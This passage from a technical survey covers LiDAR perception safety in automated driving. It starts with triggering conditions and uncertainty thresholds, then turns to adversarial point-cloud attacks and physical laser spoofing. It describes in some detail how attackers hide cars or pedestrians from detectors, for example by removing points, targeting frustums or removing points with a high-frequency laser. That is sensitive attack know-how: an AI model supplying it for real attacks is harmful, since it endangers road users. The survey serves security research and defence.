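Xing and colleagues applied the method to an automated road sweeper with a camera and two LiDARs. They identified 87 triggering conditions and tested 20 of them on a campus road, and 15 made the vehicle behave unexpectedly. Seven of the 20 concerned LiDAR. In two of those seven, the safety driver had to intervene to prevent a collision, once when water droplets covered the sensor housing and once when a thin rod stuck out over the road. The LiDARs had only 16 beams and were mounted low to detect kerbs, and the vehicle used no other sensor to detect obstacles. The tests show that the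 method found real weaknesses in this vehicle, but they did not measure how many it missed.

In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023), Zendel, Huemer and colleagues applied an established technique, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), to LiDAR. They divided a LiDAR system and its surroundings into locations, including the laser emitter, the object and the receiver, and gave each a set of parameters. Experts then combined every parameter with guide words such as "no", "less", "more" and "where else" and considered what each combination could mean. For example, they took "no reflectance" to mean an object so dark that it returns no signal, and "where else" applied to reflectance to mean a reflector whose glare surrounds it with false copies of itself. Five experts compiled 136 entries, each linked to a corresponding hazard for cameras.

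Zendel and colleagues checked whether such hazards affect both sensors at once, using about 41,000 recorded frames from Audi. Image classifiers picked out 3,455 frames in which the camera might have had trouble, and people inspected the matching point clouds. The LiDAR data showed possible or strong degradation in only 228 of the 2,691 frames with bright light, but in 426 of the 639 frames with airborne particles, which were often spray from wet motorways. In some of the frames with particles, points were missing from both the road and the vehicles on it. A camera is therefore a poor backup for a LiDAR in spray.

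Zendel and colleagues also measured some hazards in a dark laboratory. A retroreflective surface facing the sensor returned a tenth as many points as an ordinary one, and an empty acrylic stand returned a twentieth as many. The objects were about 2.5 metres from a low-cost sensor, so these figures may not hold for traffic 50 metres away. They limited their analysis to regular operation and treated deliberate attacks as a separate subject.

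Both methods depend on experts to imagine what could happen, and give little indication of how much each condition matters. Researchers have since combined expert lists with data. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of probable causes, to model why a LiDAR detector misses objects. Experts proposed the links, for example that weather affects the road surface, which affects reflections, which affect the rate of misses.

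Simulation lets researchers vary one weakness at a time. Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, altered the point cloud directly, without modelling the weather that might have caused the change. In a scenario with speeds of up to 80 kilometres an hour, they removed all points beyond a certain distance. With 45 metres of visibility, the vehicle behaved safely. At 30 metres, about two-thirds of the runs ended in a collision, and at 20 metres all of them did. When they added noise to the point cloud, every run led to hazardous behaviour at a density of 0.75 per cent, but collisions appeared only at about 6 per cent.

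More recent tools also automate the search for scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents to generate layouts with features such as occlusion, clutter and narrow passages, and runs them in a simulator. If the vehicle violates a safety boundary, the software flags the scenario as area 3 and saves the layout as a reproducible record of the triggering condition. The layouts use a coarse grid of symbolic positions, so the search may miss failures that depend on moving an object by a few centimetres.

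### Testing one threshold in different conditions

After engineers identify rain as a potential triggering condition, they still have to determine whether the detector works well enough in it. Patel and Jung studied this in October 2026 with ensembles of four PointPillars networks. Disagreement between an ensemble's members can provide an estimate of its uncertainty, and the software can discard uncertain bounding boxes before they reach the planner.

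They measured uncertainty in two ways. If $m$ networks (three or four) propose boxes $b_k$ for the same car, with confidence scores $s_k$, then

$$u_s = 1 - \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{k<l}\mathrm{IoU}(b_k,b_l), \qquad u_e = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k,$$

where a network that proposes no box has a score of zero. The spatial measure $u_s$ rises as the boxes overlap less, and the existence measure $u_e$ rises as the networks become less confident that a car is there.

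The software accepts a detection if its uncertainty does not exceed a threshold. Patel and Jung wanted to limit the share of accepted boxes that were wrong, calculated per frame and then averaged. A box was wrong if it did not match an annotated car with an IoU of at least 0.5. They fixed target limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent in advance, and looser limits of 5 and 10 per cent for exploration. Learn then Test, a statistical method, can select a threshold that keeps this share within a limit with 95 per cent probability, but the guarantee covers only data like those used to select the threshold.

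They therefore took thresholds selected in one condition and used them unchanged in another. They compared near with far detections, divided at about 35 metres in KITTI and 21 metres in nuScenes, and clear weather with rain in nuScenes. As a control, they exchanged thresholds between the two datasets, each with its own detector. For each transfer, they calculated a confidence interval for the share of wrong boxes. They counted the target as met if the interval lay entirely below the limit and as exceeded if it lay entirely above. Otherwise, the result was undetermined.

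Counting every frame as independent evidence gave definite results for 168 of the 240 outcomes. The 240 include five random divisions of the same data, so they are not separate experiments. For at least one uncertainty measure, thresholds carried from near to far distance or from clear weather into rain exceeded the 10 per cent limit in at least four of the five divisions. Thresholds carried in the opposite directions always stayed within it. At the 1 per cent limit, no threshold failed after a change of weather, and the results for distance were mixed.

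In KITTI, 76 per cent of distant detection boxes were wrong, compared with 34 per cent of near ones, and the spatial measure was also worse at separating correct boxes from wrong ones at a distance. In rain, the existence measure separated them about as well as in clear scenes, with a standard score going from 0.844 to 0.856, where 1 is perfect. But wrong boxes became more common, and their average share among accepted detections rose from 9 to 17 per cent. A developer who checked only the standard score would have missed this increase. The rainy scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

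Thresholds that met the 1 per cent limit after a transfer kept at most 29 per cent of the ensemble's correct car detections. With so few detections, a planner would rarely brake for a nonexistent car but would often fail to brake for a real one. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects.

### How many recordings are enough

Frames from the same drive are not independent. Annotated nuScenes frames are half a second apart, so one oddly shaped bush can produce the same wrong box many times. Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with whole recordings as the unit, either a 20-second nuScenes scene or a KITTI drive. Only five of the 240 outcomes were then definite, all of them favourable and all for nuScenes at the 10 per cent limit.

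The reason is a shortage of recordings, which a short calculation makes clear. Take the simplest case, in which each recording either contains a failure or does not, and suppose that the true failure rate is just above the limit $\alpha$. One recording is free of failures with a probability of about $1-\alpha$, and $n$ independent recordings are all free of them with a probability of about $(1-\alpha)^n$. To conclude from a clean set that the rate is within the limit, with an error probability of at most $\delta$, one needs

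$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-\alpha) \le \ln\delta$. Since $\ln(1-\alpha)$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the minimum is 299 recordings. This zero-failure bound is close to $3/\alpha$ for small $\alpha$, the same factor of three as in the braking example.

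The 299 recordings are enough only to select a threshold. Testing that threshold in the new condition requires another 368 recordings, because Patel and Jung split the allowed error probability equally between the two possible wrong conclusions. Both numbers are minimums that assume no failures. In the simple case above, one recording with a failure raises the minimum from 299 to 473.

The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, of which 68 were left for selecting thresholds and 67 for testing them. Only 9 to 12 scenes in each part were rainy. KITTI supplied 45 drives, about 20 in each part. Even the loosest limit, 10 per cent, requires 29 recordings for selection and 36 for testing, so there were too few rainy scenes and too few KITTI drives to support any of the limits. No dataset had nearly enough recordings to support the 1 per cent limit.

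The failures in the frame-by-frame analysis were probably not caused only by mixing frames from the same drive. When Patel and Jung kept each recording in one part but still counted frames, every transfer that had failed in at least four of the five divisions did so again. The error probability is still not guaranteed. For an undetermined result, they recommend recording more data and treating the condition as unverified until then. If a target is clearly exceeded, the supplier can select a separate threshold for that condition, or the manufacturer can restrict where the car operates or add a safeguard elsewhere in the system.

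The bound also assumes that the test recordings are drawn independently from the same distribution as the situations the car will meet in the field. Rain in Boston and Singapore may not represent rain in Norway, but a manufacturer can address that by recording in Norway. An attacker also breaks this assumption, as in the three-sensor estimate, and more recordings do not help. Recordings of ordinary traffic cannot limit how often the detector would miss a car when someone has placed an object beside it to lower the car's detection score.

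## Sparse adversarial perturbations of point clouds

To make a detector miss a car, an attacker with a copy of the detector can take a recorded point cloud, estimate which points the car's detection score depends on, and change only those.

### Limits on distance and on number

Developers train a detector by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the predicted boxes depart from the annotated ones. An attacker leaves the detector alone and changes its input so that the same number rises. Let $P$ be the original point cloud, $f$ the detector, $G$ the annotated boxes and $L$ the loss. An adversarial perturbation replaces $P$ with a cloud $P'$ that solves, at least approximately,

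$$\max_{P'} L\big(f(P'),G\big)\quad\text{subject to } P' \text{ staying within a budget around } P.$$

Without a budget the problem is trivial, since deleting every point hides every car. The usual budget limits distance. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, let each point $p_i$ move by a vector $\delta_i$ no longer than $\epsilon$, which they set between 5 and 10 centimetres:

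$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \quad\text{for every } i.$$

An attack can respect this limit and still move all 120,000 points of a KITTI scan. A sparse attack limits how many points change, which is the L0 count:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\} \le k.$$

A single overall distance can be the same whether an attack moves many points slightly or a few points far. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) combines the movements of all points into one norm. With the Euclidean norm, moving 100 points by 10 centimetres each gives $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$ metre, and so does moving one point by a metre. The L0 count, which is the number of points moved, is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second.

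Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, put both quantities into one objective. They attacked classifiers, which give a single label to the point cloud of a single object. With $a_i = 1$ for each point that moves and 0 for the rest, they minimise

$$\lambda_1\|a\|_0 + \lambda_2 D(P,P')$$

on the condition that the label changes. $D$ is a distance between the clouds, and the two weights set how much the attacker cares about each term. The exact problem is NP-hard in general, and trying every combination is hopeless: there are more than $10^{73}$ ways to choose 41 points out of 1,024. Kim and colleagues therefore let each $a_i$ take any value from 0 to 1 and replaced the count with the sum of these values, so that they could use gradients to search for a solution.

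### Shifting, removing and adding

An attacker can shift existing points, remove some, or add a small set $Z$ of new ones:

$$P' = \{p_i + \delta_i\}, \qquad P' \subset P, \qquad P' = P \cup Z.$$

Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, compared shifting, removing and adding points on eight detectors. Their strongest shifting attack moves points in 40 small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step pulls back any point that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original position. Their removal attack deletes the most influential points first. Their addition attack copies the most influential points and then shifts only the copies.

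They reported the mAP ratio, which is mean average precision (mAP) under attack as a percentage of mAP without an attack. mAP is average precision averaged over the object classes. On KITTI, the ratio averaged 47 per cent when points could shift by up to 10 centimetres, 62.5 per cent after removing 2 per cent of the points, and 82 per cent after adding 164 points.

Of the three attacks, shifting points did the most damage, but it can move every point in the scene. Removing 2 per cent of a full KITTI scan would delete 2,400 points, more than the 2,000 or so that Sun and colleagues reported for a fully visible car 5 to 8 metres ahead. In a simulated scene from *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025), removing 1 per cent of the points effectively erased the target. Only the attack that added 164 points was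 sparse relative to both the scene and a nearby car.

PointPillars had the worst result under shifting, with a ratio of 7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the network's use of each point's offsets within its pillar, which turn a movement of a few centimetres into a large relative change in the input. When they retrained the network on coordinates and intensity alone, the ratio rose to 64 per cent. Changing the width of the pillars made little difference.

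### A toy detector

Suppose a detector scores a car by adding up contributions from ten points, and reports the car if the score is at least 0.50. One point contributes 0.30, another 0.20, a third 0.10, and the remaining seven 0.05 each. The intact car scores

$$0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 7 \times 0.05 = 0.95.$$

Removing the strongest point leaves 0.65, which is still enough to keep the car in the output. Removing the 0.20 point as well leaves 0.45, and the car disappears.

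Only one of the 45 possible pairs of points hides the car when removed, so removing two points at random has a 1 in 45 chance of hiding it. Each random removal lowers the score by 0.095 on average, so the expected score doesn't fall below the threshold until five points are removed, when it is 0.475. Even then, exactly half of the 252 possible sets of five points hide the car, namely those that include the 0.30 point. If an engineer tested this detector by deleting four points at random, it would still detect the car 77 per cent of the time, although deleting the right two points always hides it.

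The attacker has an advantage because the points contribute unequally. If all ten points contributed 0.095, any five would work equally well. With a real detector, the attacker has to estimate the contributions, because they are not given and rarely add up so neatly.

### Estimating a point's influence

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, define the contribution of a point as the rise in the loss when it is missing:

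$$c_i = L(P \setminus \{p_i\}) - L(P).$$

Measuring this directly takes one run of the network per point, and far more runs to cover combinations. Zheng and colleagues approximated it for classifiers by imagining that the point slides towards the centre of the object, where it reveals little about the shape. If $r_i$ is the point's distance from the centre, its saliency score is

$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^{2}.$$

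One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives the scores of all points at once. For detectors, Zhang and colleagues used the length of the gradient, $\|\partial L/\partial p_i\|_2$. This is a cruder guide to which points to remove, because it measures how much the loss changes when a point moves slightly, and a point can matter a great deal even if moving it slightly has little effect.

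The scores also depend on which other points are present. If two points in a PointPillars pillar have almost the same value for a feature, the network keeps only the larger value, so the gradient runs entirely through that point and the other looks irrelevant. Once the attacker deletes the first point, the network uses the second point's value instead, and the feature hardly changes. Attackers therefore remove points greedily, deleting the highest-scoring ones, recalculating the map for those left, and repeating. Zheng and colleagues deleted five points per round. After they had removed 200 of 1,024 points, the accuracy of PointNet, an early point cloud classifier, was 44.3 per cent on a set of computer-designed objects, compared with 87.7 per cent when the same number were removed at random.

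A further difficulty is saturation. Consider a score $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$. The gradient there is zero, although taking $x$ away altogether would cost the whole score. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline $b$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b + t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt.$$

In the example, with $b = 0$, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average, 0.5, times the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

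Gradients can mislead an attacker in other ways. SECOND, a widely used detector, divides space into small boxes called voxels and starts from the average of the points in each, so all points in a voxel have the same gradient. A shifted point may also land in a different voxel, which the gradient does not account for. When Zhang and colleagues shifted points by up to 7 centimetres in the direction that, according to the gradient, should have reduced SECOND's accuracy most, its mAP rose to 103 per cent of the normal value. Reversing the direction worked better, reducing mAP to 71 per cent of normal at 10 centimetres. Perturbations calculated on a different detector, PointRCNN, reduced it to 50 per cent. The failure of one gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

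### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can run the detector but not look inside it can find damaging sets of points by trial and error. *LiDAttack* does this with a genetic algorithm. It runs the detector on several candidate sets, keeps the most damaging ones, and combines and alters them to make new candidates. As in simulated annealing, it sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that the search is less likely to get stuck.

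Gkillas and colleagues used a version of this to add 20 points, a very small change even for one car, within half a metre of each target's box. They ran the detector at most 1,000 times per target, and the attack reduced SECOND's mAP on KITTI from 70.4 to 52.5.

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results from LiDAttack in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. Across four detectors, on nuScenes and on recordings from the driverless-car company Waymo, precision typically fell by less than 2.6 per cent. They conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. That seems too strong, because in the same study an attack that used gradients to add points cut PointPillars' average precision for nuScenes cars by 85 per cent. Damaging inputs therefore exist for that detector, but the black-box search did not find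 them under its constraints.

### Isolated objects

The most striking claims about sparsity concern attacks on classifiers. In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, Tan and Kotthaus (2021) fooled popular classifiers almost every time by shifting a single point. Kim and colleagues changed the label of about nine objects in ten by manipulating around 4 per cent of each object's 1,024 points.

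The strongest recent result is the sparse cooperative attack in *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao et al., December 2025). The paper notes that most earlier sparse attacks treat each point's effect as independent, as the toy detector does. In a real network, moving two points together may have a large effect even when moving either one alone has little. For example, if two points both supply the same maximum in a feature, an attacker has to move both to change it.

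Their method first takes the 256 points with the largest gradients. It then builds up a set, one point at a time, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the effect of moving one point changes when another moves. If $A$ is the block for the points already chosen, $C$ the block for a candidate and $B$ the block linking them, the candidate joins when

$$C - B^{\top}A^{-1}B$$

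has only positive eigenvalues, with a tiny tolerance for numerical error. Together with the same property for $A$, this means that the loss curves upward in every direction in which the chosen points can jointly move. Finally, the attack optimises the movements of those points alone.

Tang and colleagues justify this test with Jensen's inequality, but they print the inequality in the wrong direction for a convex function. The corrected version still favours combining points because their attack minimises this loss, and the measured success rates do not depend on the derivation.

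Those success rates were 100 per cent against four classifiers on two benchmarks, ModelNet40 (computer-designed objects) and ScanObjectNN (scans of real indoor objects), and the attack moved an average of 32 to 62 of the 1,024 points. In the same comparison, Kim and colleagues' method succeeded on 89 per cent of the ModelNet40 objects against PointNet, and on 55 per cent against a newer classifier, even though it moved about 200 points.

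Tang and colleagues also varied the number of points the attack moved. With only two points, it still succeeded against PointNet on 88 per cent of the ModelNet40 objects, but the Hausdorff distance (the largest gap between a point in either cloud and its nearest neighbour in the other) was 19 times as large as with about 30 points. An attacker who can move very few points has to move them further, which makes a simple filter for stray points more likely to catch them.

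Tang and colleagues did not attack a detector, so these percentages do not carry over to a car's detector. A classifier receives one object, already cut out from its surroundings, and assigns it a label. The attack succeeds if the classifier labels a bed as a bookcase. A detector also has to find the object. To hide a car, the attacker has to push the score of every box that responds to it below the threshold, because the planner still receives any box that remains.

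### Full scenes

*LiDAR-SHIELD* is a testing tool for networks that process whole LiDAR scenes. The detector stays in its own software environment and, on request, returns a description of itself, its output, or the gradient at a given input. Gkillas and colleagues can therefore run the same attacks on different detectors without rewriting them. They tested SECOND and PointPillars on KITTI and on 3,000 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator. The table gives the mAP ratios as percentages.

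| Attack using gradients | SECOND, KITTI | PointPillars, KITTI | SECOND, CARLA | PointPillars, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift points by up to 10 cm | 65 | 11 | 73 | 3 |
| Remove 1.5% of points | 68 | 57 | 85 | 80 |
| Add 300 points, each shifted up to 0.5 m | 65 | 76 | 78 | 94 |

The 300 added points are about a quarter of 1 per cent of a full KITTI scan, and they degraded SECOND's performance as much as moving the existing points did. Giving the added points more freedom to move did not always strengthen the attack. When Gkillas and colleagues let them shift by up to 0.7 metres, SECOND's ratio on KITTI recovered from 65 to 71 per cent, probably because some points drifted away from the places where they affect detection.

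A detector's mAP can fall because it misses cars, reports cars that don't exist or misplaces boxes. Chandorkar and colleagues separated these errors and found that their attacks mostly caused missed objects. In the remaining boxes, the attacks affected heading more than size or position, which could mislead a planner about where a car will go.

Chandorkar and colleagues also found a different pattern of weaknesses from the KITTI studies, in which PointPillars was the detector whose accuracy collapsed under shifting. On nuScenes, shifting points reduced PointPillars' average precision for cars by only 10 per cent, while adding points reduced it by 85 per cent. CenterPoint, a voxel-based detector, showed the reverse, losing 66 per cent to shifting and 4 per cent to adding. Chandorkar and colleagues used different attack algorithms and data, so the studies do not contradict each other outright,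 but a manufacturer cannot tell from one of them which operation its own detector will resist. The two newer detectors in the study, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, were far more accurate than PointPillars on clean nuScenes data but about as vulnerable overall as the older pair.

### The Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack

A laser aimed at a LiDAR tends to disturb whole sectors of its view, so researchers studying such attacks count frustums instead of points. A frustum is the wedge of space that the LiDAR sees within a small range of angles. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) examines whether an attacker could hide a car by disturbing only the frustums that matter most.

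They first mapped which parts of a car most influence a detector. For each car, they computed integrated gradients in 25 steps, starting from the nearest corner of a region 1.5 times the size of the car's bounding box. They rotated and scaled every region to the same grid of 64 by 32 cells, each about 10 centimetres across, and added up the results over many scenes to produce a single map for the class of cars. Most of the influence lay along the edges of the car. PointPillars relied most on the left corner, and SECOND on an L shape along two sides.

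To attack a particular car, the program groups the points in the region into frustums one degree wide, based on their horizontal angle from the sensor. It adds up the map values in each frustum and selects the frustums with the highest totals. It then deletes the points in those frustums or shifts them along their laser rays. Deleting and shifting gave almost the same result.

The main tests were on cars 5 to 8 metres in front of the sensor. With PointPillars on KITTI, disturbing 30 chosen frustums reduced recall to zero. Random selection had to disturb all 50 frustums in the region to do the same.

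You and colleagues also compared their attack with digital imitations of two earlier laser attacks, which disturb a block at the centre of the car. With 20 frustums on nuScenes, the new attack hid 97 per cent of the targeted cars, against 78 and 73 per cent for the earlier ones. It matched their success with 10 frustums on nuScenes and 15 on KITTI, which is 50 and 25 per cent fewer than they used. Part of this gain may come simply from avoiding the centre. A fairer comparison would be with a rule of thumb that needs no map, such as "start at the nearest corner".

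At 6.5 metres, 30 adjacent one-degree frustums span about 3.5 metres, twice the width of a car seen from behind, and 10 span 1.1 metres. You et al. also report that five frustums hid 94.5 per cent of cars at about 25 metres, but five degrees covers 2.2 metres at that distance, so the attack could disturb the entire rear of the car. The close-range results are therefore better evidence that the detector relies on a few places.

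One frustum can also contain many points. At the KITTI sensor's resolution, a one-degree frustum covers about 11 columns of 64 beams, or roughly 700 laser directions, though not all of them hit the car. When You and colleagues used their map to select individual points instead, they needed 600 on KITTI to match an earlier point-based attack, and with 1,200 they hid 91 per cent of the cars. "Sparse" can mean two points or thirty for a classifier of isolated objects, but for this attack on a detector in traffic it means a third of the view of a car, or several hundred points.

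You et al. assume that the attacker can query the victim's detector but does not know its design. Making the map requires gradients, so such an attacker would have to make it with another detector and hope that it transfers. The maps transfer well. With 30 frustums on KITTI, a map from PointPillars hid 95 per cent of the cars from SECOND, compared with 88 per cent for SECOND's own map. A map from KITTI worked as well on nuScenes as one made from nuScenes.

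Objects that the detector misses even without an attack seem to inflate attack success rates only slightly. Chandorkar and colleagues excluded these objects from their rates and counted a box as lost if its score fell below 0.15. On the Waymo data, their rates differed from the standard success rate by at most 0.02.

You et al. also tried a defence that looks for shadows, the empty areas behind solid objects. A shadow with nothing in front of it suggests that someone has removed an object from the data. Their implementation raised a false alarm in 4,561 of 7,481 unattacked KITTI scenes, because parts of ordinary scenes are as empty as shadows.

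### Limits of editing a file

In all these attacks on detectors, a program edits the point cloud after the sensor has recorded it. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues state that their attacks change the detector's digital input, not the physical surroundings. Such an experiment can establish that a damaging input exists close to a real one, but not that anyone could make a LiDAR record it.

Many edits would be hard to reproduce with a laser. A laser that changes the timing of an echo moves a point nearer or further along its ray, but a program that shifts points freely also moves them sideways. A program can also add a point behind a solid door, where no laser pulse would reach. The frustum attack avoids both problems by keeping to the rays, but You and colleagues say they did not set out to imitate any specific laser device. When they simulated aiming errors of up to about 4 degrees, typical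 of what earlier researchers had measured between frames, the success rate stayed above 94 per cent.

Greedy removal also leaves the attacker little time, because it starts from the scan being attacked and the sensor on a moving car produces a new scan every tenth of a second. A map for the whole class of cars helps because the attacker can compute it in advance. Computing the integrated gradients took You and colleagues about 52 seconds per scene on an old graphics card, but during the attack the program only has to look up values in a 6-kilobyte file.

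Zhang and colleagues argue that such changes are plausible even without an attacker, since range errors shift points, dark surfaces remove them and other cars' LiDARs add them. Each kind of change does occur in traffic, but that does not make it likely to occur by chance at the same 20 positions that a search with 1,000 attempts would pick, and none of these experiments estimates that probability.

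The tests also end at the detector's output and don't include radar, tracking of a car from one frame to the next, or braking.

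## From edited points to attacks on the road

An attacker needs access to a vehicle's sensor data to edit its point cloud directly, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *OBJVANISH*. An attacker without that access has to change something physical so that the LiDAR records false points or the detector misinterprets real ones.

### What the attacker changes

Attacks differ in where they intervene, and therefore in where the first error arises.

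| What the attacker changes | Example | First error |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the sensor | A laser at the roadside | The measured distances |
| An object in the scene | A large box that a pedestrian carries | Usually the detector's output |
| The sensor's surface | Tape on the LiDAR's window | Measurements through that part of the window |
| Data inside the vehicle | Software that deletes points | The point cloud, after a correct measurement |

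*SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on the sensors of robotic vehicles, divides LiDAR attacks into projecting a laser, shaping an object and placing an object. It argues that all of them can produce the same false points. An engineer who has only the point cloud may therefore be unable to tell which kind of attack the attacker used.

An attacker needs brief, unobserved access to the parked car to alter the sensor's surface. The attacker then does not need to aim or time anything, because the material travels with the car and blocks or bends the same pulses in every scan. Dirt and water can have the same effect by accident, as droplets did on the road sweeper that Xing and colleagues tested.

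*PhantomLiDAR* describes an attack that doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. The attacker uses electromagnetic interference to disrupt the LiDAR's receiving circuit, its beam-steering mechanism or the sensors that monitor its condition. This corrupts electrical signals before the LiDAR has turned them into points, without changing the light, the scene or the window. The attack looks more like an ISO 26262 fault than the others do, because ISO already places accidental electromagnetic interference partly under that standard.

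### Why sixty points can pass for a car

Researchers had used lasers to inject false points into a LiDAR before anyone tried to fool a detector that way. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) repeated the existing attack against Baidu's Apollo software. Their laser could cover only about 8 degrees of the sensor's horizontal view, and none of the shapes they tried made the detector report an obstacle.

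Cao and colleagues then measured which patterns the laser could produce and searched these for patterns that would raise the detector's score. A standard optimiser succeeded in 30 per cent of cases, because it tended to get stuck on patterns that no small change could improve. Starting the search from many sampled positions raised the success rate to about 75 per cent. They obtained both rates by adding the points to recorded data, within the laser's measured limits.

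Sixty points were enough to make detectors report a false car a few metres ahead, where a real one would return about 2,000. Sun and colleagues traced this to the detectors ignoring occlusion. A car that returns 2,000 points at 6.5 metres returns only about 60 at 38 metres, and a detector still has to report it. A detector that doesn't check why points are missing will also accept the same 60 points right in front of the vehicle, where no real car could return so few.

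Sun and colleagues used this to attack detectors without knowing how they worked inside. They took a 3D model of a car, computed which points a LiDAR would record when various parts were hidden, and inserted these patterns close in front of the sensor in about 15,000 KITTI point clouds. With 60 points, the attack succeeded around 80 per cent of the time on all three detectors. By contrast, none of the 20 patterns they tested that Cao and colleagues' method had optimised for Apollo 5.0 worked on the other two detectors. An attacker who exploits a weakness that detectors share needs to know much less about the detector under attack.

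### Newer sensors

Nearly all the early experiments used one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, and researchers designed the attack algorithms on the assumption that a laser could put points wherever the attacker wanted. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine LiDARs and found that this assumption was realistic only for the VLP-16.

On that sensor, though, their improved laser injected more than 6,000 points, compared with about 200 in earlier work, and could draw recognisable cars, people and text. An attacker with that many points doesn't need to exploit the detector's failure to account for occlusion, because the fake car has about as many points as a real one.

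To inject a chosen shape, the attacker has to know where the LiDAR is pointing at each moment and send a pulse that arrives exactly when the desired echo would. Many newer LiDARs fire at slightly random times, which makes this synchronisation practically impossible. Some also send pulses in pairs and accept only echoes with the right gap between them, a technique called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, so any protection against attackers is a side effect.

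Random timing does not protect against high-frequency removal, a cruder attack that Sato and colleagues developed. The attacker's laser fires so rapidly that one of its pulses nearly always arrives while the LiDAR is waiting for an echo. The sensor then records a roughly random distance, so a point that belonged to a car ends up somewhere else along the same ray. The attack could clear more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars. An earlier attack with a continuous laser had hidden only a small metal plate, and for less than four seconds.

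Lasers can also mislead the software that estimates the car's position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected moving patterns that shifted this estimate even in cities and indoors, where earlier attempts had failed because landmarks were plentiful. A car that misjudges its position could leave its lane even if it detects every object correctly.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

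In earlier laser tests on moving targets, the top speed was 5 kilometres an hour. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in 2025, describes a roadside system that finds the LiDAR on an approaching car and keeps a laser trained on it from about 110 metres away. On a private road, a person drove a car at up to 60 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. The team recorded how often a detector missed the pedestrian.

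They tested two newer LiDARs, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting. Against the AT128 they used a refined attack that concentrates its pulses in the moments when the LiDAR is scanning the pedestrian. The table gives the percentage of misses, and the attacks were run at 60 kilometres an hour.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
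|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50–60 m | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40–50 m | 11 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 30–40 m | 0 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| 20–30 m | 0 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| 10–20 m | 0 | 85 | 50 | 72 |

The Horizon results are strong because the attack hid the pedestrian almost without interruption until the car reached its stopping distance. From 60 kilometres an hour, that is about 20 metres of braking plus the distance the car covers while reacting. Speed made no obvious difference, although there were only four runs at each speed.

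The success rates alone make the AT128 results look stronger than they are. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian half the time both with and without the attack. The attack had a clear effect further away, where a car may still have time to stop once the pedestrian reappears. Sato and colleagues explain that their equipment sometimes failed to detect the LiDAR's pulses, which it needs for timing, and they expect to be able to fix this.

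None of these attacks was sparse. In stationary tests, the laser removed nearly all the points from a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. The driving tests suggested that the laser had to remove at least 95 per cent of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely. Targeting the most influential frustums might achieve this by removing fewer points, but You and colleagues tested that only on recorded data.

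In a final test, Autoware controlled the vehicle, which had an older Velodyne LiDAR. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. With the laser on, it drove into the inflatable car at a speed the team had limited to 5 kilometres an hour. When the team instead injected a false wall while the vehicle was travelling at up to 15 kilometres an hour, the vehicle stopped and stayed still until the attack ended.

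The detector in this test was a simple program that groups neighbouring points into clusters. It used no neural network, so it had not learned anything that an adversarial perturbation could exploit. The vehicle crashed because the distances were wrong, and a better-trained detector might also have failed with the same point cloud.

It is unclear how easily a car could detect such an attack. Sato and colleagues think software should easily recognise the scattered points as jamming. However, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that, from the point cloud alone, false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones and the original scene cannot be recovered. Even if Sato and colleagues are right, the software would detect only that the LiDAR data was unreliable, and would still have to choose how the car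 should respond without information about what was ahead.

### A gap in the road that looks like a car

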